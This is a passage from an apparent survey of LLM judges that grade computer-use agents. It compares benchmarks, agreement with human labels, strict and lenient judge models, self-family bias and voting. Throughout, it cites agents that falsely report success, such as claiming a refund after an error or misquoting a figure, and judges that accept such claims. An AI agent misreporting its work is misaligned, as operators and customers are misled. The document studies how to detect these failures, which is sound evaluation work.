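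On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, VeriCUA passed 28 of the 201 runs that the benchmark's own checker had failed, while a judge that saw only the final screenshot passed 56. On ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software, VeriCUA passed 7 of 129 failed runs and the screenshot-only judge passed 32. VeriCUA's numbers are lower partly because its abstentions counted as rejections, and it abstained on 22% of the OSWorld runs and 30% of the ScienceBoard runs. On the other hand, Sun and colleagues judged that the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of the 28 OSWorld runs that VeriCUA passed.

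Access alone didn't produce the improvement. In one test, a model had full access to the device but wrote a single checking script per task without looking around first. It passed 52 failed runs on OSWorld and 28 on ScienceBoard, sometimes because the script checked the wrong place. Access did help VeriCUA, though. On phone tasks, when VeriCUA could inspect only screens, it reached a decision on 45% of runs and recognised 58% of the successes. When it could also read stored data, those figures rose to 82% and 88%, with no additional false passes.

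A shop could give its judge read-only access to orders and refunds, but probably not to the customer's bank. An agent working on other companies' websites leaves most of its results where no judge can query them. For those runs, the judge has to rely on the recording.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier for long browser recordings, where the important screenshot can be anywhere. Suppose the kettle agent opens a return, tries to refund the card, gets an error, and tells the customer the refund is on its way.

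The judge writes its rubric from the task alone. It then scores the agent against the rubric once, using only the agent's actions and messages, without screenshots. The agent appears to have succeeded based on this evidence.

Next, the judge builds a relevance matrix, with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. One model call fills in each row, and all these calls can run at the same time. Here is an invented matrix for the kettle run, scored from 0 to 10:

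| Screenshot | Only the kettle returned | Refund to the original card | Report is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Order page | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 1. Return form with the kettle selected | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Refund form with the card selected | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 3. Error: refund not issued | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4. Order page with the return open | 8 | 6 | 8 |

For each criterion, the judge keeps the k highest-scoring screenshots. With k = 2, it keeps screenshots 1 and 4 for the return, 2 and 3 for the refund, and 3 and 4 for the report. If two screenshots tie, the judge prefers the later one because it's more likely to show the current state. Choosing separately for each criterion prevents several views of the refund page from displacing the return form, which could happen with WebJudge because it ranks screenshots for the task as a whole.

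The judge then examines each chosen screenshot and writes down what it shows about the relevant criteria. It uses these notes to decide which conditional criteria apply, and it checks whether the rubric contains any false assumptions, such as that the shop offers card refunds.

The judge then scores the whole rubric again using the notes. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the judge goes by the screenshot, so the kettle agent loses its points for the refund and the report because of the error message. Scoring twice helps because a model that has seen the screenshots may inadvertently fill in support for a claim the agent made without any. In one real run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%. The page it had opened gave 2.8%, and the Universal Verifier caught the difference.

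The side-effect pass follows, and another model call gives the outcome verdict. The last step lists what went wrong and where, using a catalogue of 24 error types. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, 47 of them to fill in the matrix.

Rosset and colleagues intended this design to keep the judge from missing any relevant screenshot, but its success depends on relevance scores from a model that can make mistakes. The judge is most likely to miss screenshots of side effects. For example, if the agent buys a warranty the user didn't request, the purchase isn't relevant to any criterion, so the judge may discard the screenshot that shows it and have to find the purchase in the action log.

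### How well it matches people

To test the judge, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, which has two sets of labelled runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Microsoft's experts labelled 140 runs. Annotators working for Browserbase, an outside firm, labelled another 106, with at least two people on each run. The table gives the results for the outcome verdict.

| Judge and model | Kappa, in-house | False passes | False fails | Kappa, Browserbase | False passes | False fails |
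|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the fewest false passes on both sets, though it rejects nearly a third of the successful runs. The researchers credit the design rather than the model, because the older judges improved only modestly in kappa when given GPT-5.2. That holds for kappa, but the better model accounted for most of the drop in false passes on the in-house set, where it cut the rate for WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10%. With the weaker GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 but still passed 36% of failures. Its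 design helps with any model, but it needs a strong one to bring false passes close to zero.

Both sets of labels favour the Universal Verifier. The researchers used the in-house set to develop it, so that result shows how well the judge fits runs it was tuned on. For the Browserbase set, annotators first labelled each run without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, then read its verdict and reasoning and could revise their labels. The table uses the labels from after this second step.

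On the blind labels, the judge's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. The claim that the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another holds for plain agreement (79% against 80%) but not for kappa. By the same labels, the judge passed only 5% of failures but rejected 62% of successes.

It isn't clear whether the blind or the revised labels are closer to the truth. The annotators changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were plainly corrections. One annotator had accepted the car an agent picked as the cheapest used Porsche, then noticed a cheaper one on the screen. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. Showing them some deliberately wrong verdicts would reveal how easily they defer. For now, the blind labels are the safer test of agreement, because the Universal Verifier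 influenced the revised labels, which puts the older judges at a disadvantage.

### A simple judge on 931 phone runs

Wang and colleagues tested whether elaborate judge designs justify their added complexity. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four phone agents on 289 tasks in 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each run. They agreed 88.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

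The researchers adapted five judges from earlier benchmarks and added a simple one of their own. The simple judge makes one model call containing the task, the list of actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots at reduced size. Its instructions are to count success at any point in the run, unless a later action undoes it, and to be neither too strict nor too lenient. The table shows each judge's accuracy (%) with five models.

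| Judge | Main evidence | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena | Text log | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its elements | 81.5 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| A3, essential states | Subgoals checked against groups of screenshots | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 80.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
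| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its elements and a summary of the steps | 84.9 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| Simple judge | Up to 48 screenshots and the actions | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 86.0 |

The simple judge was the most accurate with three of the five models, reaching 90.9% with Gemini, and came within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. In those three cases, its lead over the runner-up was within the margin of error. Across 25 comparisons with the adapted judges, it was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run, compared with 21,900 for SPA-Bench's judge.

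Changing the model a judge ran on often affected accuracy as much as changing the judge itself. SPA-Bench's judge gained more than 10 points when it moved from Qwen to GPT-5-mini. The model also affected the kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five adapted judges got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were false fails. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 were false passes.

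Given only the last screenshot, the simple judge was 80.5% to 85.5% accurate across the four models tested. Increasing the number of screenshots to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. When the total number of pixels was held fixed, 12 sharper screenshots and 48 smaller ones worked about equally well, but 192 tiny ones lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

In another version, the researchers gave the judge only three screenshots but added metadata (a list of the elements on each screen) and the agent's written reasoning. Neither addition raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 0.3 points. For GPT-5-mini, the metadata alone made no useful difference and the reasoning alone added 1.6 points, but the two together raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.1%. That is almost as accurate as using 48 screenshots, so text can apparently make up for missing images with some models.

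### Using the judges to rank and train agents

A judge can make mistakes and still rank agents in the right order. Wang and colleagues ranked the agents with each of the 30 combinations of judge and model, treating each agent on each of the six source benchmarks as a separate entry, for a total of 24. The ranking from the simple judge with Gemini had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Some less accurate judges moved an entry by as many as 13 places.

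Judges with higher balanced accuracy generally produced better rankings (a correlation of 0.87), which supports Collot and colleagues' advice to choose judges by balanced accuracy. Precision had no relation to ranking quality. AndroidArena's judge with Claude had 91% precision but gave the worst ranking of the 30, because it recognised only two thirds of the successes. The researchers measured accuracy and ranking quality on the same runs, so the relationship may be weaker on new ones.

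They also trained a small phone agent on the easier tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark, rewarding it whenever the judge passed a run. The table shows the accuracy and precision of each source of reward and how many easy tasks the trained agent completed at its best.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's own checking code | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
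| Simple judge, GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| Simple judge, GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Simple judge, Qwen | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate judges produced better agents, though the checking code had an advantage because the researchers also used it for the final test. The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges were equally accurate, and the agent trained with the more precise one did slightly better. This would make sense, since a false pass rewards the agent for failing. But the evidence is thin, because the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks when training ended.

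### Whether the two studies conflict

Rosset and colleagues found that an elaborate judge clearly beat simpler ones, but Wang and colleagues found that elaborate judges rarely beat a simple one. The length of the runs can't explain the whole difference, though it probably matters for the longest ones. Only 12 of the 931 phone runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the simple judge almost always saw everything, whereas web runs can last for hundreds of steps. But the run that Rosset and colleagues describe as typical had 47 screenshots, few enough for the simple judge to see them all.

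The studies also used different baselines. The simple judge gets both the actions and a broad sample of screenshots. WebVoyager's judge doesn't get the actions, and WebJudge discards screenshots, so Rosset and colleagues never tested their system against a simple judge with both kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues didn't test the Universal Verifier.

Both teams tested WebJudge, which allows a rough comparison. On the phone runs, WebJudge with GPT-5-mini was 87.6% accurate, 3.1 points below the simple judge, and used 20 times as many tokens. On the in-house web runs, it was only 72% accurate with o4-mini and 64% with GPT-5.2. The web runs seem harder to grade, or at least harder by the standards of Rosset and colleagues, who fail a run for a single false statement in the answer. When they reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successes, they rejected 8.

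The teams also emphasised different errors. The published precision and accuracy imply that WebJudge, the more elaborate judge, passed about 8% of the failed phone runs, while the simple judge passed about 14%. But WebJudge also rejected more of the successful runs, roughly 16% against 5%, and this excessive strictness made it less accurate on these runs. The Universal Verifier also tends to be strict. Such strictness suits a shop that mustn't close unresolved requests better than it suits a researcher ranking agents.

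Sun and colleagues' results on recorded runs suggest that VeriCUA's extra effort helps on the hardest recordings but makes little difference overall. On 1,019 human-labelled recordings, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, and a single call to the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 87.0% accurate. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the single call 57.0%. However, a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7% on the hard set and 89.7% overall. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per recording, so a stronger model may be the better choice unless the judge can inspect the live system.

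The studies are therefore compatible, but they leave open whether the Universal Verifier would beat a simple judge that is given enough information on long web runs. Testing this would require running both judges with the same model and comparing their verdicts with labels from people who had seen neither verdict. Until someone does that, it makes sense to start with the simple judge and add components only when they are shown to reduce the errors that matter.

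### Dividing the work among specialised judges

Grading can also be split among several prompts. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses up to seven judges that all read the same trajectory. One judge assesses whether the agent achieved the goal. Others assess the quality of its plan, whether it followed the plan, which tools it chose, how it used them, whether each step followed logically from earlier ones, and whether it wasted effort. GPA stands for goal, plan and action.

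The aim is to find mistakes so that developers can fix them, which requires more than a pass or fail verdict. The researchers used recordings of a research agent in which experts had marked every error. On 59 test recordings with 281 errors, the specialised judges together identified 95% of the errors and cited the right step for 86%. A single general judge identified 55% and cited the right step for 49%. The specialised judges identified all 129 of the most serious errors.

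A group of judges that each flag problems will catch more than one judge does, so it's important to know how often they raise false alarms. The published figures don't show this. Jia and colleagues give each judge a precision score, such as 51% for the one that checks whether the agent followed its plan. But their accuracy figures add up only if the calculation covers just the 281 marked errors. In that calculation, a "false positive" is a real error that belonged to another judge, and errors that a judge wrongly reported in a sound step aren't counted.

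A judge can also be good at finding errors but poor at grading them. The judge that looked for wasted effort caught 93% of such errors, but its scores on a three-level scale matched people's on only 36% of the test recordings. The researchers suspect that it marked agents down for faults unrelated to efficiency. Its comments could help a developer who reads them alongside the recording, but its score would be a poor basis for an automatic decision.

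Specialised judges also need evidence of what they assess. When the researchers evaluated a coding agent whose recordings contained no explicit plan, they dropped the judges that assess planning. A single judge with a long rubric may score the plan anyway, so the rubric should let it answer that the record doesn't contain enough evidence.

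## How often judges agree with people, and how they err

A judge with a good rubric and all the evidence can still reach the wrong verdict. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare its verdicts with people's on the same runs. The results are easy to misread, because a judge can match people's verdicts, or give the same verdict every time, and still be wrong.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

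Agreement is how often two graders give the same verdict. Reliability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when it grades the same run again. Validity is whether the verdict correctly reflects what it is supposed to measure, such as whether the customer got the refund. A judge that passed every run whose final report contained the word "refunded" would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would also pass runs whose report falsely said the customer had been refunded.

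Real judges can have the same problem. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced RuVerBench, which tests how well models check one criterion at a time, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, grade the same recordings of coding agents nine times. On 80.2% of the criteria, it was right in most of the nine attempts. On the rest, it was right only 10.5% of the time, so asking again would usually have produced the same wrong answer.

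Agreement with people is better evidence, but it supports validity only as far as the people are right.

### The human ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement between people as the ceiling for a judge's agreement with them. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, pairs of experts agreed on an average of 89.3% of 100 runs (kappa 0.78). The benchmark's judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 86% (kappa 0.71), which the researchers describe as close to the ceiling.

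These figures don't measure the same thing, though. If the average pair of experts matched on 89.3% of runs, the three experts split two to one on 16 of the 100 runs. The average expert therefore disagreed with the majority on about 5 runs, while the judge disagreed with it on 14. This comparison slightly favours the experts, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, but the judge is probably further behind a typical expert than the published figures suggest.

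It also matters who does the labelling. For RuVerBench, a hired team and a group of the researchers' colleagues each labelled all 2,458 criteria. The two groups agreed on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.808), and the researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the other 235 or so. The table shows the balanced accuracy of each group and some of the 18 models, measured against the final labels.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
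|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The two human groups average 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding. Compared with those averages, the best judge is as good as a person on reports and almost as good on coding. But GPT-5.4's coding score of 89.4 is better than one group's and clearly worse than the other's. The hired team had an advantage because it was the most accurate of five that tried out for the coding work, and its members had to understand Python and Linux.

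The test also favours people over judges. Whenever the two groups of annotators agreed, the benchmark treated their shared answer as correct. If both groups made the same mistake, they were marked right and a judge that answered correctly was marked wrong. The annotators also had nine detailed decision rules and feedback on a practice set, while the judges had a short prompt, so some of the judges' errors may come from the instructions.

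In other respects, the test is easier than real work, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria for being ambiguous or impossible to verify. A team that writes its own rubric will have some criteria like that, and people will disagree about them more.

The ceiling on agreement also depends on the agent being graded. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, had two people label some of the runs by three computer-use agents. The labels matched on 98.6% of runs by OpenCUA-72B, which is easy to agree about because it completes only 5.1% of its tasks, and on 89.2% of runs by the stronger EvoCUA-32B. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86 for OpenCUA-72B and 0.77 for EvoCUA-32B.

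### What has changed since 2025

In April 2025, Lù and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on web tasks. The most precise, a GPT-4o judge that read the agent's actions and a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, meaning that about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. The researchers concluded that judges weren't yet a reliable way to measure what agents can do.

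The errors were large enough to change which agent looked better. On WebArena, experts put the success rate at 42.3% for an agent based on GPT-4o and 33.3% for one based on Qwen2.5-VL. The GPT-4o judge put the rates at 50.0% and 52.6%.

However, precision was low partly because the agents usually failed. Experts passed only about 27% of the runs on the three largest benchmarks in the study. If that rate holds for the whole set, the best judge passed roughly 13% of the failed runs. The same judge grading an agent that succeeded 60% of the time would have a precision of about 90%.

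The next table therefore shows false passes and false fails as well as precision. The figures for the three newer judges are calculated from the published counts, and figures marked "about" are estimates.

| Study and judge | Runs people passed | Precision | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues, GPT-4o | about 27% | 70% | about 13% | 17% |
| *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 Mini | 41% | 88% | 8% | 15% |
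| *MM-ToolSandBox*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44% | 94% | 4% | 27% |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT 5.6-Terra | 12% | 76% | 3% | 24% |

The newer judges mark fewer failed runs as successes, but they are no better at recognising real successes. The tasks and agents differ, so the table can't prove that the models are responsible. But when Rosset and colleagues gave the WebVoyager judge a newer model and tested it on the same web runs, its errors changed in the same way. A team that last looked at judges in 2025 may be worrying about failures that the judge passes when it should be worrying about successes that the judge rejects.

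### Checking one criterion in a long record

RuVerBench has 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding trajectories. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the trajectories average 49,400. The judge receives the whole output and one criterion, and answers yes or no.

The models differ much more on the harder material. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, is within 7 points of the best judge on reports but 18 points behind on coding. To check how an agent used its tools, a judge may have to find every relevant call in a recording full of failed attempts and fixes. The answer is more often in one place in a report, although logic and factual support are harder to check than format.

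An overall score can hide a weakness on one kind of criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning criteria and 72.1 on tool criteria. The tool score matters more for the kettle task, because the judge has to check what the refund tool returned.

Small differences between the coding scores mean little. Only 145 of the 843 coding criteria were failures, and the overall score is the average of four categories. If every category has the same failure rate, the two smallest have about 16 failures each. Missing one of those failures lowers the overall score by about 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. Peng and colleagues ran the commercial models in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

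### Right on the criteria, wrong on the task

Several benchmarks have published checks of their judges. The whole-run figures for Hu and colleagues follow from their counts.

| Benchmark | Unit and sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iOSWorld* | 128 whole runs | 89% | 0.77 |
| *iOSWorld* | 1,094 criteria from those runs | 86% | 0.69 |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | 100 whole runs | 86% | 0.71 |
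| OS-RecoveryEval (Hu and colleagues) | 245 whole runs | 94% | 0.73 |
| OS-RecoveryEval (Hu and colleagues) | 4,390 criteria from those runs | 90.5% | – |
| iPrefBench | 100 runs, graded criterion by criterion | 95.7% | – |

Ranking these judges by the agreement column would be misleading, because the units differ and even a judge with high agreement can give many wrong verdicts on the runs that matter most.

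A judge can arrive at the same overall success rate as people while disagreeing with them about which runs succeeded, as happened on OS-RecoveryEval. In this benchmark, an agent takes over a half-finished computer task that contains an earlier mistake, and has to notice and repair it. Each run has about 18 criteria and succeeds only if it meets them all. People and the judge each passed 29 of the 245 runs (11.8%), but only 22 of those runs were the same. The judge passed 7 runs that people had failed and failed 7 that people had passed.

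With 90.5% agreement on criteria, there were about 417 disagreements, or 1.7 per run. Most didn't change the verdict on the run, because it had failed on other criteria anyway. If an agent has missed six requirements, the run fails whether the judge marks five or six of them as missed. But for a successful run to pass, the judge has to get all 18 criteria right. To recognise 22 of the 29 successes, it would need to be right on about 98.5% of the criteria in those runs, assuming its errors are independent. So most of the disagreements must have been on failed runs.

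The 94% agreement on whole runs is high for a similar reason. Most runs were obvious failures, so a judge that rejected all 245 would have agreed with people on 88% of them. Of the 36 runs passed by people, the judge, or both, 22 (61%) were passed by both. That 61% is the more relevant figure for a company that acts only on passes. A researcher who needs only the overall success rate can tolerate more errors if the wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out, as they happened to do here.

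An annotator may also agree with a judge more closely on individual criteria than on whole runs. Of the four annotators in *iOSWorld*, the one who agreed least with the judge on whole runs (a kappa of 0.64) agreed most on criteria (0.72). The researchers suspect this was due to borderline runs, where most criteria were met and the verdict depended on one or two.

They also found that agreement depended on the kind of criterion. The judge and the annotators never disagreed about whether the agent had tapped something, though there were only 27 such criteria, but they disagreed on 15.1% of the criteria about what the agent reported. In the kettle rubric, "selected the blue kettle" is therefore a safer item to leave to a judge than "told the customer accurately what happened".

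All 128 runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6. On 32 runs from each of two other agents, agreement was lower, at 75% for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for GPT-5.4 Mini. With so few runs, the drop may be due to chance (the plausible range for Gemini is 58% to 87%), but it is a reason to repeat the check whenever the agent changes.

### Partial credit and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues examined the leading models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In one, the judge accepts part of a requirement as if it were the whole. For example, one criterion asked for a table row with a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification, and the judge accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Another criterion required an agent to combine similar tests into one. The judge saw that the agent had combined some tests but overlooked the ones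 the agent had left separate.

This kind of error is more likely when the agent sounds confident. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. The judge, which couldn't see the page, accepted this. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim as fact.

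A third agent was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had made the purchase. The experts failed this run. Rosset and colleagues might have passed it, since their rules tell agents to stop before paying unless they have permission. Even then, the judge's reason would have been false, and a judge that reaches a correct verdict for a false reason may get the next run wrong.

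The design of the judge can make partial credit worse. *iOSWorld* tested a judge that graded each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot seemed to satisfy it. This judge wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for a judge that read the whole run. Each extra screenshot was another chance to pass a criterion wrongly, and nothing later in the run could reverse that pass.

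The other common mistake is to add a requirement. In one RuVerBench case, a criterion was about GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. The report described the filters, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it because it didn't call them a necessary safeguard. GPT-5.4 often failed coding agents for not following instructions that were optional or applied only in situations that never arose. A judge could make the same mistake with the kettle rubric's criterion about an expired return period.

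Sometimes a judge replaces the requirement with one that seems more sensible. A coding agent had instructions to address the user in Chinese but answered in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as the judge, passed it because the user had written in English. The criterion required Chinese, though many people would also prefer the English answer. A shop with an unusual returns policy should expect its judge to make the same kind of error, and should include some runs in its test set where the policy conflicts with common sense.

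### Strict and permissive models

Judge models tend to err in different directions. *MM-ToolSandBox* gave four models the same judging prompt and compared their verdicts with the experts' majority verdicts on the same 100 runs.

| Judge | Agreement | False passes (of 56 failures) | False fails (of 44 successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 2 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 9 | 7 |
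| Qwen3.5-397B | 87% | 10 | 3 |

Qwen has the highest agreement and Claude is one point behind, but they suit different jobs. If the shop closes a request whenever the judge passes it, Claude would leave 2 customers without a refund and Qwen would leave 10. If the shop sends every rejected run to a person, Claude would send 12 successful runs and Qwen would send 3. GPT-5.4 has no advantage over Claude, since it passed as many failed runs and rejected more successful ones.

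GPT-5.4 was even stricter in *iOSWorld*. It wrongly passed 1 run and wrongly rejected 27 of the 52 that people had passed, for a kappa of 0.51. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people more closely, with 14 errors in total and a kappa of 0.77.

Yet GPT-5.4 was the best coding judge in RuVerBench, possibly because of how that benchmark scores judges. It uses balanced accuracy, which gives the 145 failed criteria as much total weight as the 698 satisfied ones and so favors a judge that rarely misses a failure. RuVerBench also scores each criterion separately, so a judge that invents a requirement gets only one criterion wrong. When a judge gives a single verdict on a whole run, one invented requirement is enough to make it reject a successful run.

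A judge model that is strict on one kind of task may be permissive on another. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding but more permissive on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding but strict about facts and format in reports. GPT-5.4 Mini's errors varied even among phone tasks. It made 3 false passes and no false fails on tasks that used one app, 5 false fails and no false passes on tasks that used several, and 3 of each on tasks that required finding patterns in the user's personal data.

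Telling a permissive judge to be strict does not always improve it. Peng and colleagues tested strict and flexible prompts with six models on a fifth of the benchmark. On coding, the strict prompt raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. The flexible prompt, with instructions to accept equivalent wording, lowered the scores of five of the six models. On research reports, neither prompt changed any score by more than 4 points.

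The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. That seems doubtful, because Kimi was the strongest of the six and lost more from the strict prompt than GPT-OSS gained. The sample was also small, at about 170 coding criteria. Perhaps 30 of these were failures, with only about 3 in the smallest category, where one changed verdict would move the overall score by around 4 points. The safest reading is that "be strict" can help one model and harm another, so a team has to test the prompt with the model it will use.

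### Judges and their own model family

A judge may also favour agents built on models from its own family, perhaps because their writing or reasoning resembles its own. The evidence for this is mixed, but such a bias would be a serious problem for a company comparing its own agent with a competitor's.

The clearest case of a judge scoring its own model family higher comes from *MM-ToolSandBox*, where three judges graded the same runs by ten agents. The Qwen judge gave Qwen agents success rates that averaged 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge's, compared with 1.3 points higher for other agents. GPT-5.4 led Qwen3.5-27B by 41.5% to 34.9% under the Claude judge but trailed it by 0.1 points under the Qwen judge. The three judges' overall rankings still correlated at 0.95 or more, so a high correlation between judges doesn't rule out a large error for one family.

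The Qwen judge's leniency is another possible explanation. Several of the Qwen agents were weak, and weak agents fail more often, which gives a lenient judge more chances to pass a failed attempt. But GLM 4.6V was also weak, and its success rate was exactly the same under both judges, so leniency probably isn't the full explanation.

The same test found no favouritism by the Claude judge towards Claude agents. The Claude judge was stricter than the Gemini judge by 3.9 points on Claude agents and 4.2 points on the others, and the 0.3-point gap between those figures is negligible.

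*iOSWorld* found the opposite of favouritism: its judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, was stricter than a Gemini judge on agents from its own model family. The Gemini judge passed more runs by agents based on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini in all four comparisons, by 3 points on average. It passed fewer of Claude Opus 4.6's runs than GPT-5.4 Mini did (35.2% against 39.1%), so it wasn't simply more lenient. People also passed more of the GPT-5.4 Mini agent's runs than the GPT-5.4 Mini judge did.

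Hu and colleagues compared GPT 5.6-Terra and Claude Opus 5 as judges of 36 runs by a GPT 5.5 agent. Each judge passed one fewer run than people did. This is reassuring, but 36 runs are enough to detect only a large bias.

One of the four judges tested for favouritism showed it. Using a judge from another model family avoids the obvious conflict, but that judge may have its own preference. A better check is to have people label runs from each family that matters, then compare the judge's false passes and false fails across those families. Comparing two judges can show that they differ, but not which one is biased.

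### Batching, voting and panels

A judge that checks eight criteria one at a time reads about 400,000 tokens for a coding trajectory of average length. Checking all eight in one call would cut this to roughly 50,000.

Grading several criteria in one call can make a judge much less accurate on long recordings. In the RuVerBench tests, putting two coding criteria in one call lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 20 points and GLM-5.1's by 5. Putting five in one call lowered GLM-5.1's score by 35 points, which would leave it no better than guessing. Every model lost accuracy once a call had four or five criteria. On the shorter research reports, some scores rose and others fell, and the largest loss was 6.5 points.

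Part of the loss may come from formatting. A batched call has to return a list with an entry for each criterion, and Peng and colleagues assigned a random verdict to any reply they couldn't read. The size of the loss also varies. The *iOSWorld* judge graded about eight criteria in one call, on runs of up to 50 steps, and still agreed with people on 86% of them. It is sensible to compare batched and separate calls on a sample before choosing the cheaper one.

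Another way to spend more on grading is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a single call is right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 0.8, this comes to 0.896, so voting reduces random errors. When p is 0.2, it comes to 0.104, so voting makes the judge's consistent error even more likely to be the final verdict.

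On coding, three votes raised the six models' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and going from five votes to nine added little. On reports, voting never added more than 1.2 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine, because extra votes made its majority verdict more likely to be wrong on the fifth of criteria that it usually misjudged. Peng and colleagues suggest three to five votes, which seems right for a judge whose verdicts vary, but a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict has little to gain from voting.

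A panel of different models might judge better than a single model, because different models make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. If the criteria were the main problem, the models would all have failed on the same ones.

Judges' errors can be correlated even when their overlap is low. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of criteria, and overlap means the share of their combined errors that both make. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of criteria, and the overlap would be about 5%. An overlap of 20.6% means both are wrong on about 3.4% of criteria.

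With three such judges, the benefit of a majority vote depends on how many errors all three share, which can't be calculated from the pairwise figures. If the third judge also makes half of the errors that any two share, the majority is wrong on about 7% of criteria, compared with 10% for one judge and 3% for three independent ones. Peng and colleagues didn't test a panel, so the real gain is unknown.

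In *iOSWorld*, the judges other than GPT-5.4 agreed more with one another (0.74 to 0.90, apparently kappa) than with people (0.67 to 0.79). The judges may share mistakes, which a panel of them would repeat, or the human labels may be noisy, since only one person graded each run. Having a second person label the runs on which the judges all disagreed with the annotator would help distinguish these explanations.

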